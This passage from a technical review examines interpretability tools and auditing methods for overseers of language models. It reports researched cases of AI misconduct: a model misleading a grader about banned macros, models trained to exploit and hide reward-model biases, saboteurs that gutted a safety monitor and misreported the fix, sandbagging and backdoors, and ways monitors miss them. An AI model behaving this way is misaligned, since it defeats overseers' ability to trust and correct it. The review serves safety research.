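| Items priced over \$10 | 27.5 | 7.4 |
| Items priced over \$10 that sold more than 100 units | 74.7 | 20.1 |

In this example, knowing the dot product divides the score by 3.7 and each extra condition multiplies it by 2.7, so expertise makes up for one extra condition but not two. If circuits behave similarly, a specialist's advantage could disappear after a modest increase in the number of interacting parts.

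Lalor and Guo calculated these numbers from theory and did not test any readers. They chose an exponential curve because difficulty grows faster than the number of interacting parts, but they accept that another curve might fit better. Their method specifies what the reader knows before anyone sees the results, which avoids one weakness of cognitive load theory. They used the contents of a high-school equivalency exam and a graduate admissions test to distinguish two levels of expertise.

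The robot experiments give the score little support. Siu and colleagues found that neither the length of a specification nor its depth of nesting significantly predicted mistakes, though their specifications were all fairly short and the data showed a slight trend in the expected direction. A score for the difficulty of following an algorithm may also fail to measure what made that task hard, since participants could follow the rules and still overlook a losing plan.

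### Why the results differ

| | Robot rules, with feedback | AlphaZero's concepts | House prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners | Mostly new to formal logic | World champions | People recruited online |
| Feedback | Whether a plan followed the rules | AlphaZero's own solution | The AI's actual price |
| What they had to do | Rule out every losing plan | Recognise a promising idea | Apply a few multipliers |

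The grandmasters' expertise probably accounts for much of their success. They already knew a vast number of positions, so a dozen examples could show them a new way to combine familiar ideas. But expertise didn't help the formal methods specialists much. Siu and colleagues point out that these specialists mostly write specifications or use them in other work, and may rarely check one by hand. This fits the wider finding that expertise is specific to a narrow task.

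The experiments gave participants different kinds of feedback. The grandmasters and the people predicting house prices saw answers to the same kind of question they would face in the test. In the robot experiment, people could see from the software whether a plan was legal, but not whether their verdict on the specification was right, so someone who wrongly approved a specification could finish the session without learning of the mistake.

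The tasks also differed. A chess player who recognises a pattern can play a strong move without examining every alternative, but someone approving a specification has to rule out every way it could fail, which takes more than recognising a few good plans. The standards of success differed too. Matching AlphaZero on 47% of very hard puzzles is impressive for a grandmaster, but an overseer who gave the right verdict on 47% of models would be of little use.

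Since the studies differ in all these respects at once, they don't show which difference matters most. An experiment could separate the effects of expertise and feedback by giving novices and specialists the same specifications and telling half of each group after every answer whether their verdict was right. If the specialists improved much faster with feedback, a few sessions of such practice would be a sensible part of an overseer's training.

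The chess method looks more suitable for teaching overseers to predict a model. But it always treated AlphaZero's move as correct, which is reasonable only because the program plays better than any human. Training examples for a language model would need to include cases where the model is wrong, along with the right answers.

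## How far can an explanation be compressed before it misleads?

Training overseers takes time, so researchers have also tried to give them less to read. Any shorter explanation omits something. "Dallas leads to Texas, and Texas leads to Austin" fits on one line and is mostly right, but someone who reads only that line won't learn about the model's shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin. A compressed explanation is useful if it loses little accuracy for its length and if the reader can find out what is missing.

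### Counting bits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat a sparse autoencoder as a way of sending messages. Suppose one researcher wants to tell another what a model's activations were on some token. The sender transmits the active features and their strengths, and the receiver uses the decoder to rebuild the activations. The description length $DL$ is the number of bits (binary digits) this takes. The best explanation is the shortest one that keeps the error below a chosen limit $\varepsilon$:

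$$\min DL \quad \text{such that} \quad \text{error} < \varepsilon$$

Without the limit, the best explanation would be an empty message.

In a dictionary of $D$ features, it takes $\log_2 D$ bits to specify one feature and another $B$ bits to give its strength. A token with $k$ active features therefore needs at most about

$$DL \approx k\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

One autoencoder for GPT-2 has 25,000 features, of which 65 are active on a typical token. Recording which features are active and how strongly, with 7 bits for each strength, takes 1,405 bits per token. Recording the model's 768 raw activations at the same precision would take 5,376. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is slightly unfair, because the autoencoder recovers only 93% of the variation in the activations.

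Having fewer active features doesn't always make a description shorter. A dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible passage of 128 tokens, so that only one entry was active for each passage. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate the length of this description as 13,993 bits, but their formula gives about 2,006, because they seem to have multiplied two terms that it adds. Either figure is well above 1,405 bits. A reader would also learn nothing from such a dictionary that applied to the next passage.

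Autoencoders trained on handwritten digits showed a similar pattern. The sparsest ones learned features that looked like whole digits from the training data, and the least sparse learned small fragments. The shortest descriptions came from features that looked like pen strokes, which many digits share. A reader could learn those strokes once and reuse them.

Minimising description length can also reduce near-duplicates. Suppose two unrelated concepts each occur on 10% of tokens. An autoencoder could learn one feature for each concept, or three features that stand for the first alone, the second alone and both together. The three-feature version has fewer active features on average (0.19 against 0.20), so training for sparsity favours it. But it takes 0.954 bits per token to describe, against 0.938 for the two-feature version. If the two concepts always occurred together, merging them into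 a single feature would make sense because it would halve the description length.

Bits are still a poor measure of reading effort. The calculation leaves out the bits needed to send the decoder, because the sender transmits it once and can then use it for any number of tokens. To use the decoder, a person first has to learn what 25,000 features mean, and may never read enough tokens to make that effort worthwhile.

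Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement they call independent additivity. If $e$ is the explanation of some activity, then explaining several features together should amount to explaining each one separately:

$$e(z_1 + z_2 + \dots) \approx e(z_1) + e(z_2) + \dots$$

One argument for requiring features to combine additively is that nobody could hold all their possible combinations in working memory. A sparse autoencoder with an ordinary linear decoder meets this requirement when it reconstructs activations at one point in a model. But later layers may not respond additively, so a reader who understands each feature separately can still be wrong about their combined effect on the model's answer.

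### Shorter proofs

A stricter test is how much an explanation lets someone prove about a model. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 tiny models to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy. They all worked in much the same way: they attended more to larger numbers (about 3.4 times as much to 41 as to 40) and copied whatever they attended to.

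Running a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs would prove how accurate it is, without any understanding of this mechanism. Someone who understood the mechanism could check far fewer cases, but would have to assume the worst about everything the explanation left out, so they could prove only a minimum accuracy.

| Proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
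| Split the model into its three main paths and check each | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation of the mechanism | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder estimate of how parts combine | About 2 million | 34.9% |

Splitting the model into paths makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy it guarantees by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof by a further factor of 16 lowers the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points. The models are equally accurate in every case, but the shorter proofs establish less of that accuracy.

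Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be higher for models that fitted the simple description more closely. The guarantee can therefore serve as a score for the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this method because it assesses accuracy and simplicity together, whichever technique produced the explanation.

When the method replaces a messy component with a tidy description, small errors remain, and a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. For example, ten errors of 0.1 could add up to 1.0, although errors with random signs would usually partly cancel, leaving about 0.3. When Gross and colleagues simplified several components separately, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became worthless. They suspect there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors cancel. If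 so, some reassuring facts about large models may have no short proof.

A short proof isn't necessarily easy to read. The longest proof in the table, which tries every input, is the easiest to understand. Gross and colleagues also report that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the models. Still, overseers could make a habit of assuming the worst about whatever an explanation omits, since people probably tend to do the opposite when they read a convincing summary.

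### Automated supernodes

Researchers usually compress an attribution graph by grouping its features into supernodes. Patel and colleagues automated this with GPT-5 mini, which describes each feature from five passages that activate it and the words it promotes. The model then groups the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest to groups in batches, and merges, renames or drops groups. This costs three to six cents for a small graph and around 60 cents for one with about 585 features, whereas doing it by hand takes a researcher an hour or two.

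They compared the results with human annotations of 15 graphs:

| Grouping | Features grouped | Supernodes | Right feature chosen | Right passages chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 33.7 | 6.6 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Pipeline, top 50 features | 26.9 | 7.1 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Pipeline, all features | 207.5 | 8.3 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | – | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The scores come from two tests, both taken by a language model rather than a person. In the first, the model reads a description of a supernode and picks which of ten features belongs to it. In the second, it picks the five passages out of ten that activate the supernode's features.

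The comparison may also be unfair to the human annotators. The wrong options came from features the annotators had left ungrouped, which made up most of the graph. Some of those features probably fitted the annotators' supernodes quite well, which would make the right answer harder to pick.

The pipeline grouped six times as many features as the annotators did, using fewer than two extra boxes. A reader would see two diagrams of similar size, but each box stands for about five features in the annotators' diagram and about 25 in the pipeline's. A box with 25 features covers more of the graph, but it is also more likely to include a feature that behaves differently from the rest.

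Nearly two-thirds of the features in these graphs remain outside any box. The pipeline instructs the language model to leave out grammatical features and to drop groups with no clear connection to the prompt or the predicted answer. This makes the diagram readable but could remove what an overseer is looking for. When a model recommended chocolate in a soup, the features that revealed why were about a scoring system's biases, which have no obvious connection to soup. The instructions make an exception for specific and interesting concepts, so the pipeline might have kept those features. Patel and colleagues didn't test a case like this.

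The pipeline missed the intermediate step on three of the 100 prompts about capitals. Two of those graphs contained the relevant features, but pruning had removed them all from the third. Strengthening the intermediate supernodes made the right answer more likely and suppressing them made it less likely, so the supernodes represented something the model used.

The pipeline failed on arithmetic. Earlier research had found that language models add numbers by parallel routes, one of which computes the final digit while another estimates the size of the total. Patel and colleagues ran the pipeline on about 200 addition prompts and had a language model sort the names of the resulting 1,885 supernodes. Only 12 names described an arithmetic mechanism. About 65% referred to something visible in the prompt, such as a digit or a plus sign, and another 29% indicated only that the model was about to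 produce a number.

Yet the arithmetic supernodes scored 87% on choosing the right feature and 70% on choosing the right passages. A group of features that all respond to plus signs is easy to describe and recognise, so it scores well even though it doesn't show how the model adds. An overseer who relied on these scores would not know that the diagrams no longer showed the mechanism.

### Grouping by effect

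One likely cause of the failure is that the pipeline groups features by their descriptions and ignores the arrows between them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group a model's neurons by what they do on a set of prompts. For each neuron, they calculate how much each word of the prompt contributed to its activity, and how much the neuron raised or lowered the score of each candidate answer. If $a$ is the similarity between two neurons' inputs and $b$ is the similarity between their effects, the overall similarity is

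$$s = \frac{2ab}{a + b}$$

with negative values of $a$ or $b$ counted as zero. Suppose that two neurons respond to exactly the same words, but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it. Then $a = 1$, $b = 0$ and $s = 0$, so the software has no reason to group them. An ordinary average would have given 0.5.

A language model then describes each group, and another predicts the group's inputs and effects from the description. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real values. On eight hand-made groups from a Dallas graph, an expert's descriptions of the inputs scored 0.78 and the software's scored 0.77. For effects on the answer, the expert's scored 0.65 and the software's scored 0.81. But the software wrote 20 descriptions of each group and kept the highest-scoring one, an advantage the expert doesn't seem to have had.

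Arora and colleagues also studied a prompt that sometimes makes Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, give dangerous medical advice. The user is in a hurry, complains about "ridiculous" earlier advice, and has five pills left over. In the published example, the model recommends taking all five at once. The researchers sorted the neurons behind this behaviour into 20 groups, then switched each group off or doubled its activity. These are some of the resulting rates of harmful advice:

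| Label of the group | Switched off | Unchanged | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 28% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 28% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 28% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 28% | 38% |

The "pills safety redirect" group behaves as its label suggests, since the model gives much more harmful advice without it. The "medication safety deflection" group also sounds protective, but harmful advice stopped when the researchers switched it off and became somewhat more common when they doubled it. An overseer who strengthened this group to make the model safer would have made it slightly worse. The label "unsafe pill advice framing" is also misleading, since switching that group off doubled the rate of harmful advice.

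These results don't settle what the two groups do, because switching off a group can disrupt the model in ways unrelated to its label. Arora and colleagues found another group whose removal also stopped harmful advice, and they think this group helps the model follow instructions in general. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, that an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does. An overseer only needs to know that a sensible label can predict the wrong effect.

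### Can a score identify the good labels?

If automated scores were reliable, overseers could skip low-scoring labels. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested four common scores on features from two language models, varying the collection of texts, the random sample of passages, the language model that wrote the descriptions, and the wording of the descriptions.

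On the smaller model, the random sample of passages accounted for 59% of the variation in one widely used score. The type of autoencoder accounted for less than 7%, though researchers often use such scores to compare types. Averages over all the features looked fairly stable, but the ranking of individual features did not. For three of the four scores, the ten best features in one random sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as they would by chance, or less.

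This is a serious problem for anyone deciding which labels to trust, because a different sample could produce a different list. Comparing the descriptions wouldn't reveal the problem, since they stayed similar even when the scores changed a lot. The score that tests whether a language model can tell which passages activate a feature was more consistent than the others. Van der Ben and colleagues measured only consistency, so even a consistent score might not reflect how well a person would understand the feature.

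### From activations to prose

A natural language autoencoder dispenses with the list of features and describes the model's activity in ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026. It uses two language models, a verbaliser that turns activations into text and a reconstructor that turns the text back into activations:

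1. The researchers record the target model's activations $h$ at one token, usually in a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
2. They insert $h$ into a fixed prompt for the verbaliser $V$, in the place where a word would normally go. The verbaliser writes a few short paragraphs about it.
3. The reconstructor $R$ reads only those paragraphs and produces its own version of the activations.
4. The researchers compare the two versions and adjust both models to reduce the difference.

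Training minimises the average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(V(h))\|_2^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the real activations as targets. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning. It tries several descriptions and receives a higher reward for those that bring the reconstructor's output closer to $h$.

Both models begin as copies of the target. An untrained copy writes nonsense when it receives activations in place of a word, so the researchers first train both on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude reads a passage and describes what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of it. The verbaliser therefore starts by imitating another model's guesses, and it keeps their style throughout training. A further penalty discourages it from drifting into unreadable text.

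The quality score is the fraction of variance explained, where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation:

$$FVE = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|_2^2}$$

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 means it is perfect. The summaries alone score 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raises this to 0.6 to 0.8. Even then, between a fifth and two-fifths of the variation is missing from the reconstruction, and a reader can't tell from the text what the missing part concerned.

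The two models might develop a private code, in which the text means something different to the reconstructor than to a person. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning. It fell much further when they cut the text to two or three sentences or removed its contradictions, so a reader who asks for a shorter or neater version will evidently lose some information.

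### What the prose revealed

Anthropic used the method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of the model sometimes replied in Russian to messages entirely in English. In one such conversation, the explanations mentioned Russian well before the reply, even before the user mentioned vodka. They suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

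In another case, the auditors gave the model a sum with the answer 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had relied on an answer it worked out beforehand. An attribution graph supported the claim that it had worked out the answer early, with features for "ends in 91" active before the calculator ran. Deception also appeared in the explanations, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

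A third case comes from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview. The instructions for a task banned macros, a kind of programming shortcut, but the model used one and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. The explanations described this line as a way to mislead the grader, but the model's visible output never mentioned misleading anyone.

The researchers also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, and found them in more than 5% of conversations on ten of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never voiced the suspicion. But the method misses some cases. On a test that tempts the model to blackmail someone, the method detected suspicion less often than reading the output did, partly because the researchers examined only 50 tokens from each conversation.

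The researchers edited an explanation to test whether it reflected something the model uses. The model had been asked for a rhyming couplet, and the explanation mentioned "rabbit" before the model had written the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. When they added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations, the model switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

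These cases are a good reason to use such text to find hypotheses. But the researchers chose them, so they don't show how often an explanation misleads an auditor.

They also do not remove the problem of volume. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each token it explains, so a complete account of a 300-token reply would run to 150,000 tokens, or more than 100,000 words, and someone would still have to choose which tokens to read about.

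### Invented details

The explanations contain many false claims. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such inventions confabulations. They found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and that even false claims usually had some connection to the passage. Claims that recurred across several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

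More training doesn't seem to solve the problem. On the Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat while the quality of the writing declined. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes confabulation as growing during training on three families of open models. Its alternative method, which models the range of activations that fit a description instead of a single best guess, limits that growth. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) also reports fewer false claims after several changes, such as giving the verbaliser activations from more than one layer and token. In that study, results on every test improved early in training, but long training could make the explanations less useful for some auditing tasks.

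In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that the goal itself is flawed. The reconstructor needs only enough information to identify the right activations, and a false description can supply that. For example, "the blue house where the mayor lives" may lead a visitor to the right door even if the mayor moved out years ago.

An experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports this argument. For each of 40 conversations, it compared the reconstruction score of the true account of an activation with the scores of eight alternatives. When the alternatives described other activations, the true account scored higher in all 320 comparisons. When they were fluent versions of the true account with one, two or four false claims, it scored higher only 56–64% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A high reconstruction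 score is therefore good evidence that an explanation belongs to a particular token, but weak evidence that any one sentence in it is true.

Overseers usually care about one sentence of an explanation, the one that says whether the model suspects a test. An explanation that gets this point wrong but the subject, tone and language right could have almost as high a reconstruction score as a correct one. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) observes that this score is nevertheless the main criterion people use to judge these explanations.

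Claims about the passage are also easier to check, because anyone can read the passage, but nobody can look up whether a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this indirectly. They rewrote test prompts to look more realistic and confirmed that signs of suspicion tended to become less common. This supports using the frequency of those signs to compare sets of conversations, but it doesn't verify the explanation of any single conversation.

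### Asking for less

An overseer with a specific question may not want several paragraphs about every token, and could instead ask an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that rewording a question could shift their scores by ten percentage points. One oracle, asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, invented a theory about memorable brand names. The researchers think such errors are harder to spot than a verbaliser's, because the question suggests what a plausible answer would look like. They used a simple training method with a narrow set of questions, so better oracles may be possible.

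The Jacobian lens gives the reader a few words instead of sentences. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many tokens to get one fixed conversion from a layer's activations to words the model may tend to produce. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some tokens add enough noise to corrupt the average. Their version groups similar activations, calculates a separate table for each group, and largely discards the groups that give poor results. In their preliminary tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

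A fixed conversion leaves less room for made-up details than a language model that writes paragraphs. But a reader can't tell from a list containing "Texas" and "Austin" which one led to the other.

### New words and conversations

Some ideas inside a model may be hard to compress because people have no word for them. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing words for these ideas, and for human ideas that people want to teach to machines. A good new word would be general enough to use in many contexts but specific enough to be informative. They demonstrated the approach by teaching a language model one new word that controls the length of its responses and another that makes them more varied.

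A new word could turn a long description into a single chunk, but like an unfamiliar name for a supernode, it saves time only if the reader sees it often. Both demonstrations also concern ideas people can already express, so they don't show that a person can learn a concept that existed only in the machine.

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that the model should explain itself in conversation. It would infer what the person already knows and adapt its explanation to that. This could avoid both the excess detail that hinders experts and the gaps that confuse beginners. The person could also ask about one part without reading the rest.

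The proposal depends on the model's cooperation. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues accept that it may sacrifice completeness, which makes it less suitable for high-stakes safety work with models that might deceive people. A model that can estimate what a listener understands can also estimate what they are likely to miss. The proposal is also hard to evaluate, because the person's questions shape the explanation, so two people may come away with different accounts of the same model.

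Even an honest summary can hide gaps that an attribution graph shows. The graph includes its error terms as nodes, so the reader can see where the explanation is incomplete. In the scrambled malware request, the researchers could see from those nodes that they couldn't trace the refusal to its source. A paragraph about the same refusal could read smoothly and give the reader no reason to suspect a gap. Fluent text may therefore add to the overconfidence that people already show after reading explanations.

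### Checking a summary without reading everything

An overseer can start with the claims that are easy to verify, such as whether a quotation or name mentioned in the explanation appears in the prompt. If several such details are false, the overseer should trust only the explanation's general theme, and preferably only if that theme recurs at neighbouring tokens.

Random checks are a good way to estimate how accurate a summary is overall. If a fraction $q$ of its claims are false and the overseer checks $n$ of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false claim is about

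$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

When one claim in ten is false, checking 20 claims at random gives an 88% chance of finding an error. Random checks are much less likely to find a single important omission. The automated supernodes left about 377 of 585 features ungrouped. If only one of those revealed a dangerous motive, an overseer who read 20 of them at random would have a 5% chance of seeing it.

Targeted searches are a better way to find omissions. The overseer can use software to list the most influential features that the summary left out, then search the rest for words connected with a particular worry, such as "grader" or "test". The second search is necessary because an important route can be weak, as in the chocolate example. Neither search will find a concern that nobody thought of, or anything hidden in an error term.

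Claims about causes need to be tested by experiment, with the prediction written down first. If a group of neurons is labeled "medication safety deflection", switching the group off should make harmful advice more common. In Arora and colleagues' experiment, that prediction would have failed at once, and the overseer wouldn't have needed to read any of the group's 23 neurons.

It also helps to have a colleague or another language model rewrite the summary with its most important claim reversed. The overseer can then look for an experiment whose result would differ depending on which version is true. Suppose the original claim is that the model broke a rule to please a grader, and the rival claim is that it misunderstood the rule. The overseer could reword the rule more clearly and see whether the model still breaks it. If no practical experiment can separate the two versions, the overseer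 shouldn't base a decision on that claim.

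## Do specialists with these tools find what is wrong with a model?

An auditor often starts without a specific question, such as which of two rival explanations is right, and has to find out whether anything is wrong with the model at all. Researchers study this with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden fault and a group of specialists investigates it without knowing what the fault is. The first group knows the answer, so it can check the specialists' verdict.

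### Four teams and a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known game in March 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The model to be audited was the kind that recommended chocolate in soup. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, an automated scorer that predicts which responses people will prefer. Marks and colleagues trained their model on invented documents describing about fifty biases of reward models, then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. It also exploited biases it had encountered only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

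This aim produced dozens of odd habits. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, which describes a later round of the game, reports that the model also asked for tips and broke coding conventions. An auditor wins by finding the single aim behind all these habits.

Four teams investigated the model in 2025. The three that could examine its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not find it.

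This result doesn't establish that interpretability helped, because the fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, and either gap could explain its failure. Four teams is also a very small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a 25% chance that it would be the team with the least access.

The successful teams used sparse autoencoder features, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. Anthropic later explained that the interpretability tools had worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour back to the training data. An auditor who finds a feature that is active on a strange reply can look for training documents that also activate it. In this game, those documents described the biases in plain English, so the auditors could use features to search the data without understanding the mechanism that connected a bias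 to a reply.

That is encouraging for overseers with limited working memory, but it depends on having a document that explains the fault. A model that learned a bad goal from millions of small rewards might have no such document. Natural language autoencoders may help, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI agents using them could win a version of the game without the training data.

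Some methods needed neither the data nor the model's internals. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares two of them. The auditor either gets the model to write the user's side of a conversation or has it continue a passage about an assistant that behaves strangely. Marks and colleagues had trained their model to keep its secret when it spoke as the assistant, but it revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples with the first method and 11.4% with the second. At 11.4%, twenty samples would give a 91% chance of at least one such clue.

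### Repeating the game's model

Sheshadri and colleagues trained a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, and made it better at keeping the secret. Both methods failed almost completely on this model. So did an automated interrogator, even when the researchers told it what to look for.

They then looked inside the model with a sparse autoencoder. For each feature $j$, they added up its activity $a_j$ at the point where the model's reply begins, over all the prompts $p$ in a set of training conversations:

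$$S_j = \sum_p a_j(p)$$

They examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One was active where the model exploited a bias, such as when it gave a country's population for no reason, used unnecessary decimal places, recommended films or urged users to vote. It was also active on the invented documents. A person can easily manage this search, since reading 20 features takes only a few minutes.

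Recognising the right feature is harder. In the original Llama, the feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms, but also to text about machine learning. An auditor who read a label such as "technical content" might well move on to the next feature. Sheshadri and colleagues already knew the secret when they searched, and they say they can't tell whether the feature would have led an auditing team to the secret.

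Sheshadri and colleagues' result is stronger than the original in one respect, because their autoencoder had not been trained on the invented documents. The autoencoder in the 2025 game had been, which probably made it more likely to have features for the biases.

### Three saboteurs

Anthropic uses existing Claude models to help develop new ones, so a model acting against the company could insert bugs into Anthropic's safety research. Anthropic audits each new model before release partly to rule this out. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a lighter version of that audit on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic.

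To make the saboteurs, researchers told a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and recorded what it did. They then deleted the instruction and the model's private planning from the recordings and trained new models on what remained. One saboteur was asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It emptied the monitor's lists of phrases that indicate deception or self-preservation, then reported that it had "simplified the risk detector" and that the service was fixed.

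An automated agent ran about 2,100 test conversations with each model, starting from about 700 instructions. It summarised and scored each conversation, then wrote an overall report. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to judge all five models without knowing which were saboteurs. Even spending the full two hours on one model would have allowed only about 3.4 seconds to read each of its conversations.

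| Model | Training | Sabotage evident in the agent's report or average scores? | Bowman's estimate that it was a saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Internal knowledge of Anthropic | – | Under 50% |
| Second baseline | Also documents based on Claude's constitution | – | Under 50% |
| Coding and questions | Subtle sabotage | No | Over 97% |
| Coding and documents | Subtle sabotage, with a motive for it | No | Over 97% |
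| Coding only | Blatant sabotage | Yes | Over 97% |

Bowman was right about all five. The agent alone would have caught one saboteur out of three, even though it had nearly always described and scored the individual conversations correctly. The evidence disappeared when the agent combined them. If $k$ conversations out of $N$ each score $d$ points higher than usual, the average rises by only

$$\frac{k\,d}{N}$$

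If 20 of the 2,100 conversations contain clear sabotage and score six points higher than usual, the model's average rises by 0.06. If a harmless but erratic model scores two points higher than usual in 210 conversations, its average rises by 0.2, so it looks worse than the saboteur. All five models in the test were somewhat erratic, which hid the two subtler saboteurs. Treutlein and colleagues say the scores would have exposed all three saboteurs if they had been compared with the released version of Sonnet 4.5, which behaved much better.

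Bowman found most of the evidence by opening the conversations with the highest scores. The score for bizarre behaviour was useful, though it isn't an obvious place to look for sabotage. He still missed some clues. For example, when given the words "The next time I'm deployed," one saboteur continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors.

Five correct verdicts are unlikely to be luck, since tossing a coin for each model would get all five right about 3% of the time. The test is weaker evidence of how often the audit would catch saboteurs, because a method that caught only 37% of them would still catch three in a row about 5% of the time.

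These models were also easy targets, because nobody had trained them to hide their sabotage or to recognise a test. A model that sabotaged more carefully might do only slightly worse work than it could, in ways that look like honest mistakes. No single conversation would reveal the sabotage, so an auditor would have to compare average performance over many tasks. Treutlein and colleagues haven't seen their agents make such comparisons well.

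The UK's AI Security Institute studied ten methods for detecting a related problem, sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests. The study was set up as a game in which one team built sandbagging models and another tried to identify them. The second team couldn't reliably tell the sandbagging models from honest ones.

Bowman relied on what the models wrote and did, including their written reasoning, and did not need a description of their activations. Mechanistic detail would have added little because the sabotage was so open. It is more useful when a model's words and actions look innocent.

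### Comparing neurons before and after training

One way to limit the detail an auditor has to read is to look only at what has changed. In November 2026 Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a model that had received extra training with the same neuron in the original. A neuron affects the rest of the model by adding

$$a\,\mathbf{w}$$

where $a$ is its activity on the current text and $\mathbf{w}$ is a fixed list of numbers. Someone can therefore check whether training changed what a neuron responds to, what it adds, or both.

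They tried this on models with three kinds of known fault. Some had a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour. Others showed emergent misalignment, where a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. The rest showed subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the text seems unrelated to that trait. The comparison identified neurons behind the trained behaviour and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. It also led to auditing methods that work from the weights, so the auditor doesn't have to guess which prompt would trigger the fault.

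Reading only the labels of neurons that extra training changed could save an auditor a lot of time. If the training noticeably changed one in a thousand of the roughly 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a token, the auditor could read the changed neurons' labels in under an hour, compared with almost 800 hours for the full set.

An auditor who reads only a neuron's automated label may still miss what the neuron adds. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in a Llama model that adds the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, a question about a password cracker called John the Ripper and one about who wrote a Gospel. Its automated label is based on when the neuron is active and leaves out the name. An auditor who also checked what the neuron adds would see the connection immediately. Shone and Dunlap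 estimate that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer, so a description of what a neuron adds should usually be short.

Their other case shows how examining a model's internals can reveal that a reassuring test result is misleading. Developers sometimes use "unlearning" methods to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and then check that it fails questions about it. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. An overseer who saw only the low test scores could approve a model that still had the knowledge, which someone might find a way to extract.

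A comparison of this kind needs an earlier version of the model without the fault. Developers have those versions but outside auditors often don't, and a fault that arose in the original training would be present in both models. (The games have the same bias, since researchers usually plant a fault by giving extra training to a sound model.)

### Why two teams changed their priorities

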